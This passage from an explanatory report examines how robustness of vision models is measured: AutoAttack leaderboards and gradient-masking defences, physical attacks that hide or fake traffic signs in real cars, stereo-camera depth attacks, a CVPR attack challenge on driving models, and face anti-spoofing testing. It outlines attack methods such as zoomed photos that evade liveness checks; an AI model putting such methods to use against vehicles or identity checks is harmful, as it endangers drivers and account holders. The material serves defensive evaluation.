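The organisers added a warning to AutoAttack after testing a k-Winners-Take-All model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but Square Attack did much better than the three gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The warning now appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. Anyone may also submit a lower score from a different attack, and the leaderboard ranks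 models by the lowest score known.

### The leading models and what they give up

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under attack. Its developers published it in 2024 and had trained it on 300 million extra generated images. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. The leading CIFAR-100 model correctly classified 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

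*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in four RobustBench categories in July 2026, none newer than 2024. On ImageNet, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.12%, by a model with a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

According to Bunzel, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are right on 99.5% of unaltered images. The leader of the CIFAR-10 list makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on such images. The list also contains one ordinary model, which is right on 94.78% of unaltered images and none under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only about one point higher than the leader's, so comparing the two understates how much accuracy the leader gives up.

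Part of that gap comes from differences in design. To control for this, Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. Robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Just over half the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but leaving these out barely changed the average. A buyer who expects few attacks may consider this too large a loss of accuracy, and can't calculate the loss from the leaderboard.

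Robust accuracy also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that many models were much less robust on deer than on other CIFAR-10 classes. They also found that most robust models are underconfident. The average gap between a robust model's confidence and its accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 points for an ordinary model. An insurer that used such a model and sent uncertain cases to a human assessor would send far too many, unless the developer corrected the confidence scores first.

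### Defences that do well only against AutoAttack

Anyone can download AutoAttack, so a developer can run it after every change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The model may then get better at withstanding AutoAttack's four attacks but not others. RobustBench invites outside attacks partly to prevent this overfitting to a public test.

MeanSparse shows how a fixed test can overstate a model's robustness. It adds a step to an already trained robust model to suppress small variations in the model's internal signals. This seemed to help against AutoAttack. Testers then ran Auto-PGD and replaced the added step with a substitute when computing the gradient, which is the same method that defeats rounding.

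| Base model | Base model's lowest known score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 model from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one or two points turned into a loss. Without the adapted attack, MeanSparse would rank first on both lists.

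A defence called Stable Neural ODE fell further. Its developers added a new block to a 2021 model that scores 66.56%. The modified model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it fifth. But when testers also used adversarial examples made on the original model, the modified model's score fell to 64.20%, lower than the original's, and it now ranks sixteenth.

Only three of the 20 highest CIFAR-10 entries (two MeanSparse entries and Stable Neural ODE) scored more than half a point lower under another attack than under AutoAttack. All three add a component to a model that was already robust. For six entries that rely on adversarial training, other attacks lowered the score by at most 0.06 points. Ten of the 20 have no lower score on record, which may only mean that nobody has submitted one.

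This evidence does not prove that the developers tuned their defences to AutoAttack, because an added component can mask gradients by accident and produce the same score. Either way, AutoAttack seems reliable for models with ordinary adversarial training and less reliable for models with an added component.

### Other kinds of change

A high score on the main leaderboard shows resistance to slight changes spread over every pixel. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust models under four different limits on how much an attacker could change an image. One capped the sum of all changes at 12, where a change from black to full brightness counts as 1. This is an eighth of the total that the usual 8/255 limit permits on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 × 8/255, or about 96), but the attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels.

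One CIFAR-10 model, trained against the usual kind of change, kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It kept 9.1% under the limit on the sum, and a stronger set of attacks reduced this to 7.8%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A trained model can do worse than guessing because an attacker can work out which change will mislead it, but cannot influence a random guess. Another model, trained against concentrated changes, kept 51.7% under the limit on the sum but about 36% at 8/255.

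Worst-case accuracy also fell below chance in the larger study of 16 models that Talluri cites. That result depends on how strong the attacks are, so a multi-attack benchmark has to choose attack strengths carefully. It also has to report the worst result alongside the average, because the average can rise while a model remains weak against one attack.

RobustBench has no category for stickers or patches, though Croce and colleagues named patches as a possible addition. Most of its entries are for 32 × 32 pixel images. Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real product.

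### What a curve shows that one budget hides

Suppose one model fails on every image once an attacker can change pixel values by 9 levels, while a second fails on half of the images at 6 levels and on the rest only at 20. A leaderboard that uses the standard limit of 8 levels would rank the first model far ahead, with a score of 100% against 50%. At 10 levels, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%, so a buyer who relied on the leaderboard but faced attackers able to make slightly larger changes would choose the wrong model.

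A minimum-norm attack avoids choosing a budget in advance by looking for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of that change for image $x$, the robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images that need a larger one:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[d(x) > \epsilon\right]$$

Plotting this for every budget gives a curve, which should reach zero once the budget is large enough.

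Scionis and colleagues found that rankings depend heavily on the budget. When they varied the limit on overall length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under the usual per-pixel limit. Some movement is inevitable, since a ranking at a budget of zero is a ranking by clean accuracy. They found only one pair of models that changed places above the standard per-pixel budget, so the standard ranking may hold up reasonably well for somewhat larger per-pixel changes.

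A curve is only as reliable as the attacks used to produce it. AttackBench, the framework that Cinà and colleagues used to expose weak attack software, gives every attack the same number of queries, so that none looks stronger simply because its inventors let it run for longer. It then scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the best result that all the attacks together achieve. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the comparison did better at any budget, though someone might still invent a better one.

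AttackBench tests each attack alone, although attacks work best in combination. Scionis and colleagues extended it with a program that combines attacks, adding queries to whichever attack lowers the curves most per query. They built the combinations using 17 models and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images for each model.

With 12,000 queries per image, the new method did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 unseen models under the standard limit on the perturbation's overall length, and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under the usual per-pixel limit, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, even though it never needed more than about 6,700 queries. The new method has an advantage for other kinds of perturbation and for complete curves, but these results give no reason to distrust AutoAttack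 under the per-pixel limit.

Curves can also save a buyer money, because extra queries can only lower a model's curve. A buyer who has tested one product with 12,000 queries could test a rival with 4,000 and reject it if its curve is already lower than the first product's everywhere. If the curves are close, the buyer can continue the same test. Rejecting the rival early is sound only if the first product was tested thoroughly enough, because a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

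Scionis and colleagues also reduce each curve to a single score, based on the area under it. This avoids picking one budget, but it counts budgets that may not matter to the buyer. They advise looking at the part of the curve that fits the intended use. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could get an undeservedly high score. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, as a check against this.

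### Random changes and worst-case changes

Some researchers would rather measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model still gives the right answer after a random change. PRBench is a benchmark for this. If $D$ describes how likely each change is, the quantity for one image is

$$\Pr_{\delta \sim D}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right]$$

Probabilistic robustness can differ greatly from worst-case robustness. In the linear model with 3,072 pixel values, a change chosen by an attacker shifts the score about 55 times further than a typical random one. If the correct class leads by 0.7, an attacker with full access succeeds every time. A random change would have to shift the score about 40 times further than usual to alter the answer, so the model's probabilistic robustness on that image is practically 100%.

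The case for probabilistic robustness is that most cameras are exposed to dirt, rain and noise far more often than to attacks. A worst-case score is the same for a model that fails on one change in a billion as for one that fails on half of them. A developer who trains for the worst case may also lose accuracy on clean images to prevent an event that never happens.

Those who want worst-case figures reply that attackers do not choose changes at random. Even an attacker who did could keep trying. If one random change in a million fools the model, its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%, but someone who can test a million changes has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The score also depends on $D$, so a developer can get a high one by choosing mild changes. Probabilistic robustness is useful for estimating how often a product will fail in ordinary use, if $D$ resembles those conditions,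 but a seller should not present it as evidence of security.

### What a seller's AutoAttack score is worth

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a final one. Used that way, it removes the most common causes of inflated scores, because the developer can no longer choose a weak loss or a bad step size, or average the results of several attacks. If a seller's model uses ordinary adversarial training and the attacker is likely to make slight changes to many pixels, the score is probably close to what a skilled outsider would find. If the model has added components, the buyer still needs someone to write an attack for them. If the attacker could use a sticker, the buyer needs a different test.

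Few sellers are likely to publish a paper and give outsiders their model's parameters, as RobustBench requires. Sellers can run AutoAttack privately because its code is public, but then they decide which version of the model to test, which images to use and whether anyone sees the result.

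## Commercial traffic-sign recognition tested in real cars

A car on sale to the public is one of the few commercial vision products that outsiders can test without the seller's help. Testers can show it a sign and watch what the dashboard displays. They can't see the model's parameters or its confidence, so they usually build attacks on open models and hope that these transfer to the car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition in real cars. They presented it at the security conference NDSS in 2025 as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there. In its taxonomy, NIST calls both physically realisable evasion because the attacker alters an object rather than an image file.

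### Four cars and three published attacks

The researchers tested traffic-sign recognition in four car models from leading US brands. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested, so a buyer can't use the study to choose a car. They informed the companies of the results.

The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks. Only three published hiding attacks had worked in the physical world against models their inventors had no access to, so these three seemed the most likely to fool a commercial system. The researchers used two open object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to make the altered signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign correctly, and repeated each test to get a success rate.

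Some attacks worked every time on certain functions, and in those cases the commercial system was much more vulnerable than the open models that academics usually attack. But success on one car or type of sign did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had implied. One of the three attacks had worked against a commercial system in its inventors' own tests, but that success did not generalise either. Earlier tests of commercial systems had each covered a single vehicle model, sometimes unnamed, so they could not show whether an attack would work on other cars.

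The low overall success rate does not prove that the cars are robust, because all the attacks were transfer attacks. An attacker who extracted the model from a car might do much better.

### A sign that stays in memory

Wang and colleagues found another likely reason for the low rate. They showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and 60 seconds later the car still had the sign in memory. Once these systems detect a sign, they store its type and location until the car has finished responding to it, typically by passing the place where it stood. The researchers call this spatial memorisation and found it common in commercial systems. The design is sensible because a passing lorry may block the camera's view of a real sign.

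The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs only one success. Suppose the camera takes 50 frames as the car approaches, one detection is enough to store a sign, and each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames succeeds throughout the approach with probability

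$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 5% of frames works at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

In a test of the model alone, the first attack would appear nearly perfect and the second nearly useless. In the car, however, the second is about twelve times as likely to work as the first.

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive images are almost the same. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames a second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames. If glare or an awkward angle lets an attack succeed in one frame, the attack will probably succeed in the next as well. In the extreme case where an attack succeeds in either all 50 frames or none, the hiding attack works 95% of the time and the appearing attack 5%, the same as their per-frame rates.

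The rule for storing a sign matters as much. *AdROD* (2026), a study of a defence for object detectors, simulated a car that begins to stop only after detecting a stop sign in at least three frames within a short period, including two in a row. The table shows the result of applying a similar rule to the same two attacks, with all 50 frames counted as one period.

| What the car needs before it acts | How frames behave | Hiding attack works | Appearing attack works |
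|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | Independent | 8% | 92% |
| One detection | Succeed or fail in groups of ten | 77% | 23% |
| Three detections, two of them consecutive | Independent | 90% | 10% |

Requiring more detections before the car acts protects it better against false signs but leaves it more vulnerable to attacks that hide real ones. Which error is worse depends on the road. Missing a stop sign can cause a crash at a junction, while a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway can make a car brake suddenly in front of other traffic. A tester can't tell from the model alone how the carmaker has made this trade-off.

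### Measuring success for the whole system

Earlier studies usually reported the share of frames in which an attack fooled the model. Wang and colleagues proposed metrics that take the memory into account. They divide the approach into stretches of road and measure the attack's success in each. They then divide it again into possible detection moments, each as long as the distance the car travels in the minimum time it needs to store a sign. A hiding attack must succeed in all of these moments and an appearing attack in at least one. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, the chances for the whole approach are

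$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_i p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

With the same $p_i$, a hiding attack is never easier than an appearing one. The researchers' simplest example is an attack over two stretches of road that always fails in the first and always succeeds in the second. It scores 50% by the old metric. By the new one, it scores 0% if it is meant to hide a sign and 100% if it is meant to make one appear.

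The new metrics can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose there are eight detection moments, and at each one a hiding attack works 80% of the time and an appearing attack 40%. Over the whole approach, the hiding attack succeeds only 17% of the time, compared with 98% for the appearing attack.

A faster car has fewer chances to detect a sign. If a car can read a sign from 40 metres and needs half a second to store it, it has eight chances at 10 metres per second and four at 20. The same hiding attack then succeeds 17% of the time at the lower speed and 41% at the higher speed. In the *AdROD* simulation, the undefended model also got rapidly worse at responding to attacked stop signs as the car went faster.

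When Wang and colleagues applied their metrics to published attacks, average white-box success fell from about 56% to about 7%. Average success was about 13% for hiding attacks transferred to another model. One kind of improvement to an attack seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to success by the old metric but only about one at system level. These figures were calculated from tests on open models and are not success rates in the four cars. They also depend on how long a car takes to store a sign, which varies by product.

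The memory may not explain all the failed attacks on the cars. An attack built on YOLO v5 may not work on a different model, whether or not the car has a memory. The researchers describe the memory only as one potential major factor, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the car.

### When 71% success caused no violations

An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers shows that an attack can score highly against a model tested alone yet fail against a complete driving system. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed altered stop signs and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four open detectors recognised each sign at each distance, then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with object-tracking, planning and control software.

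The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of between 5.2% and 71.2% against the detector alone. The researchers ran each combination ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, for a total of 150 runs. The car never ran a stop sign, because it always started tracking the sign before it had to brake. One attack, for example, often hid the sign at 20 to 25 metres, but the detector recognised it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs only about 15 metres to stop.

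The 71.2% is also a misleading measure of the detector, YOLO v2, because it is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges. YOLO v2 could not recognise even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away.

| Distance | Unaltered sign recognised | Altered sign recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
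| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. The attack added only about five percentage points, and from 10 to 20 metres the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. A tester should therefore count only the distances at which the model can recognise an unaltered sign, just as testers of image classifiers usually count only the images the model classified correctly before the attack.

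The simulation dropped detections at random according to the rate for each distance, so it treated frames within each range as independent. If real misses cluster in consecutive frames, the car could lose the sign for longer than in the simulation. Thirty runs per attack are also too few to rule out a rare failure.

More importantly, the attacks had been designed to fool only the detector. When the researchers designed an attack on the car's whole system, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. As with the academic defences re-tested in 2018 and 2020, resisting older attacks was weak evidence of security, so a carmaker can't treat tracking or memory as a proven defence.

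Later work has found similar gaps. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studied patches carried by pedestrians and found that several attacks often fooled the model but did not make the vehicle stop. The reason is still unclear. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, notes that real driving systems switch between algorithms depending on the situation, and that even simple error tolerance can change the outcome. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware, where the model's outputs control the vehicle and so affect what the camera sees next.

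Outside tests of a bare model can therefore overstate or understate the danger to a car. They overstated it when 71% success on a detector led to no violations, but understated it for the commercial functions that failed every time. They would also understate it for any appearing attack that rarely fools the model but needs only one success, so claims about a car have to be tested in the car. Tests of the bare model are still useful, because they are cheap and can show why an attack works. The model's weaknesses would also matter more if a carmaker used a software update to change the rule for storing signs.

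### A false sign that worked in 97% of runs

If the memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should do well against commercial systems. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested such an attack on cars from two leading brands in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study. The team drove each car past an altered image ten times per scenario, with the image either straight ahead or at the side of the road, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not count again in the next run.

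The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the attack, cars and signs differed from those in the earlier study. The sample is also small. Ten successes in ten runs would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 74%. All the runs took place on a sunny afternoon.

The people who ran this test also invented the attack and chose the cars, signs and weather. Someone without a stake in the attack should repeat the test before a regulator relies on the 97%.

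It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the researchers' altered images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Most people were not fooled, but a car that reads such an image as a sign is making an error that some people make too.

A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard display, but it has to come early enough to affect the driving. Ma and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. Their attack stopped the car in all ten runs, while three older versions never did. One of the older attacks worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. The new one worked from as far as 30 metres.

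### Depth cameras and driving models in 2026

An attack on a driving system can work without involving signs or machine learning. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and works out an object's distance from how much the object shifts between them. If the object has a repeated pattern, such as identical stripes, the software may match a stripe in one picture with the wrong stripe in the other and get the distance wrong.

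Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, tested attacks on two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, and on open algorithms and models. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a test with a real vehicle, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

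The study used commercial cameras and included a real-vehicle test at a controlled site, but it did not show that a production car running its own software would brake. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error with no attacker involved. This makes the flaw more urgent than its usefulness to criminals would suggest. A carmaker could look for it in ordinary test drives, but a laboratory that ran only gradient-based attacks on the sign detector would miss it.

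The researchers found that existing defences did not work and developed new ones, which outsiders still need to test.

A contest at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference tested open models, not real cars. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams tried to make driving models give wrong answers to questions about traffic scenes. Each of the two phases used 200 scenes with six camera images each. In the first phase, the teams attacked DriveLM-Agent, a model they knew. In the second, the organisers also ran the attacks on Dolphins, whose identity they kept secret.

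The best score rose from 56.81 in the first phase to 76.63 in the second, but neither is an attack success rate. A language model gave each answer a mark for correctness, $C$, out of 100. The organisers scored the attack on each question as

$$(100 - C) \times S \times 0.99^{n}$$

where $S$ measures how similar the altered images are to the originals, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of characters added to the question. The formula doesn't subtract mistakes that the model would have made anyway. If its ordinary answers earned an average mark of 60, a team that changed nothing would score 40. The scenes and the mix of models also changed between the phases, so the higher score in the second doesn't show that the attacks had become stronger.

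The rankings are more informative. The winner of the first phase finished fifth in the second, and another team rose from eighteenth to second. Some of this movement occurred because teams changed their methods, and two teams were left out of the final ranking because they did not submit reports. Still, success against a known model was a poor predictor of success once a hidden model counted for half the score. An outsider who attacks a car by using an open model as a substitute for the car's own faces the same problem.

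*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, found that researchers rely heavily on digital datasets and that only a minority have shown their attacks working in real, changing weather and light.

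## Anti-spoofing claims in face recognition and outside tests

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision, a Californian seller of face recognition software, of making claims it could not support. IntelliVision's former parent company sold a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that used the software to let people in by recognising their faces. The table compares the claims in the FTC's *Complaint* with the evidence the agency alleged.

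| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the top 100 algorithms in NIST's tests in December 2023, ranked by how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person |
| Training on millions of faces | Training on about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of their pictures |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates in NIST's tests that differed by sex and region of birth |
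| Anti-spoofing that "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Too little testing to support such an unqualified claim, and no testing of how the anti-spoofing worked for different demographic groups |

The accuracy claim was easy to check because IntelliVision had sent its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST publishes the results. The FTC cited no outside test of the anti-spoofing claim and gave no figure for how often a photo fooled the software. It called the accuracy and training claims false or misleading, but the anti-spoofing claim "false or misleading, or... not substantiated". Commissioner Ferguson wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the company had "insufficient evidence to support that categorical claim".

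A lack of evidence for IntelliVision's claim does not show that its software failed. The software may have stopped nearly every photo, but the company had said that photos could not fool it at all, and no number of failed spoofing attempts can prove that.

Ferguson also pointed out that "bias" has several meanings, and argued that a seller who doesn't say which one it means must be able to support every reasonable reading. By the same reasoning, a seller who calls a product "spoof-proof" without naming the attacks must be able to show that it resists every kind of attack the term could reasonably cover.

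No court ruled on the allegations. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the charges. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025, after the FTC received no public comments.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids IntelliVision from making claims about how well its software detects spoofing unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must run and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. For each test, the company must record the date, method and results, the number and source of the images and people, and any changes it made to the images. It must also keep anything that contradicts the results, so it can't discard unfavorable tests. It doesn't have to publish these records,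 but the FTC can demand to see them.

The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC. But IntelliVision may run the tests itself, and the order doesn't specify which spoofs it must try or how many may succeed. The FTC guidance *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?* (Ensor, 2024) warns other sellers that they too need proof when they make a claim, and that testing afterwards is not enough.

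US policy on AI has changed since then. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI wrote customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. The law firm expects the agency to keep acting against false claims about what AI products can do, the kind of claim the IntelliVision order covers.

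### Two error rates and the worst attack

A face recognition system usually needs two checks. The first compares the face with a stored picture. A good photograph of the right person could pass this check, so the second tests whether a live, undisguised person is in front of the camera. Engineers call the second check presentation attack detection, liveness detection or anti-spoofing. Passive systems analyze only the picture or video, while active ones require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

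An attacker may want to pass as somebody else, for example to get into a bank account, or to avoid recognition, for example by a casino that has banned them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's test of anti-spoofing software, calls the second aim "evasion". The word has a broader meaning in NIST's attack taxonomy.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these systems. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attackers:

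$$\text{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacks accepted}}{\text{all attacks}}\qquad\text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine users rejected}}{\text{all genuine users}}$$

Lowering the threshold at which the software treats a picture as an attack stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. A system that rejected everyone would have an APCER of 0%, so an APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold.

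An average APCER can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester tries six types of attack 100 times each. Five types never work, and the sixth gets through 30 times. The average APCER is 30 out of 600, or 5%, but the rate for the sixth type is 30%, and a fraudster who discovers that type will use only that one.

The average also depends on how many easy attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds 500 printed photos and the software catches them all, the average falls from 5% to 2.7%, although the product is no harder to fool. The rate for the worst type of attack stays at 30%.

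### Laboratory tests that sellers commission

Sellers commonly cite a pass from an accredited laboratory such as iBeta as proof that their anti-spoofing works. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains how these tests work. The ISO standard sets no difficulty levels or pass marks, so iBeta defined its own three levels of attack. The seller pays for the test. A product passes only if it lets no attack through, but it is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users.

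iBeta publishes the names of the sellers that passed, but not their error rates. If a bank has 10,000 genuine applicants, a certified product could turn away 1,500 of them or none, and the certificate would look the same. Some sellers publish their own BPCER, but many do not. A list of passes also doesn't show how many products failed.

Laboratories paid by the sellers whose products they test may have a conflict of interest, as credit-rating agencies paid by bond issuers did before 2008. Paravision, which sells face recognition, argues that there is no conflict because somebody has to pay. When a test allows no successful attacks, the laboratory has little room to score leniently, so the choice of attacks matters more. Paravision has a reason to play down laboratory certificates, because it did very well in a competing government test.

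### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

For its 2023 test, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit up to two algorithms each, free of charge. It received 82 prototypes from 45 developers and ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. It published the results under the developers' names.

NIST chose nine publicly known types of attack and at first planned to keep its choice secret so that developers could not tune their software to it. After the test, it named only the three types that several developers could detect well: photos on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks, and protective face masks worn against infection.

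The table shows the share of impersonation attacks in still pictures that algorithms missed, at thresholds that reject 1% of genuine users. The last column gives the results for one algorithm, idrnd-001, from the US company ID R&D.

| Attack | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
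| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 42% |

ID R&D could truthfully have advertised that its algorithm caught every photo in a government test, but it missed 42% of two other types of attack. It was still one of the best in the test, in the top ten for every row of the table.

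Every algorithm did worse on zoomed-in photos, some much worse, because the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view. One algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed none of the ordinary photos but ranked outside the top ten on the zoomed-in ones, so it missed at least about 6% of them. Some algorithms may have been detecting hands and edges as much as the photo itself. A fraudster can remove these clues by holding the picture closer to the camera.

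An algorithm's ranking depends as much on the threshold as on the attack. Aware's algorithm, the best at stopping 99% of type 4 attacks, would have to reject 20% of genuine users to do so. At the threshold that rejects only 1% of genuine users, it did not make the top ten. A bank and an airport could therefore reasonably choose different products from the same results.

Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, so a buyer might gain more from combining several products than from finding the best one.

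NIST's secrecy makes it harder to design software for the test, but it also stops buyers from finding out which attacks defeat a product. The test covered only passive software, so its results don't apply to systems that ask the user to move or that use special hardware such as infrared sensors. The results are also getting old, and NIST's list of its face analysis reports, which runs to August 2025, includes no newer one on anti-spoofing.

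### Homeland Security's tests on ordinary phones

The US Department of Homeland Security has more recent results from a facility in Maryland, where it tests remote identity checks that people complete with a phone. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update reported the anti-spoofing results in March 2026 in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

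According to Paravision (2026), the test used 645 volunteers and several phones, including an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7. It included three classes of attack. Class A attacks use cheap methods such as printouts and screens, class B attacks use masks and cut-out photos, and class C attacks need special hardware or more money.

Only two of the 18 systems met all the department's minimum standards. Eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users, but only Paravision's stopped enough attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected about 0.5% of genuine users. The other system that met the standards was an active one from Idemia, which accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

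Identy.io's active system was the only one to stop every attack, but it did not meet all the standards. It rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A bank that loses thousands of dollars to each fraud might still prefer it to the two systems that passed.

Cheaper attacks sometimes work better than more expensive ones. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware's passive system stopped every class C attack but accepted too many attacks overall. A buyer who saw only the class C result might assume that printed photos and simple masks would fail too.

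An earlier round of tests found larger differences. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The active systems accepted genuine users between 41% and 94% of the time. Their error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults. The systems and the standards changed between the two rounds, so these results can't show whether products have improved.

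The passive systems judged pictures and videos that the testers had collected earlier. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), only the active systems went through the whole process with real users. A passive product might therefore do better or worse with its own camera software.

Homeland Security publishes error rates under aliases and each company decides whether to reveal its own, so even an independent test doesn't prevent selective advertising. Incode, for example, announced that it was among the top performers and had the second-lowest APCER of the passive systems. It also said that its passive system met the standards for genuine users and speed. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER standard, so Incode's must have missed it. If Paravision is right that the next-best passive system had an APCER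 eight times its own, Incode's was about 14%.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | Laboratory test (iBeta) | NIST, 2023 | Homeland Security, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacks | The laboratory | NIST | The organisers |
| What outsiders know about them | Three levels of attack | Three of the nine types | Three classes, with examples |
| Who pays | The seller | The government | The government |
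| What the tester publishes | Names of sellers that passed | Error rates by attack type and developer | Error rates under aliases |
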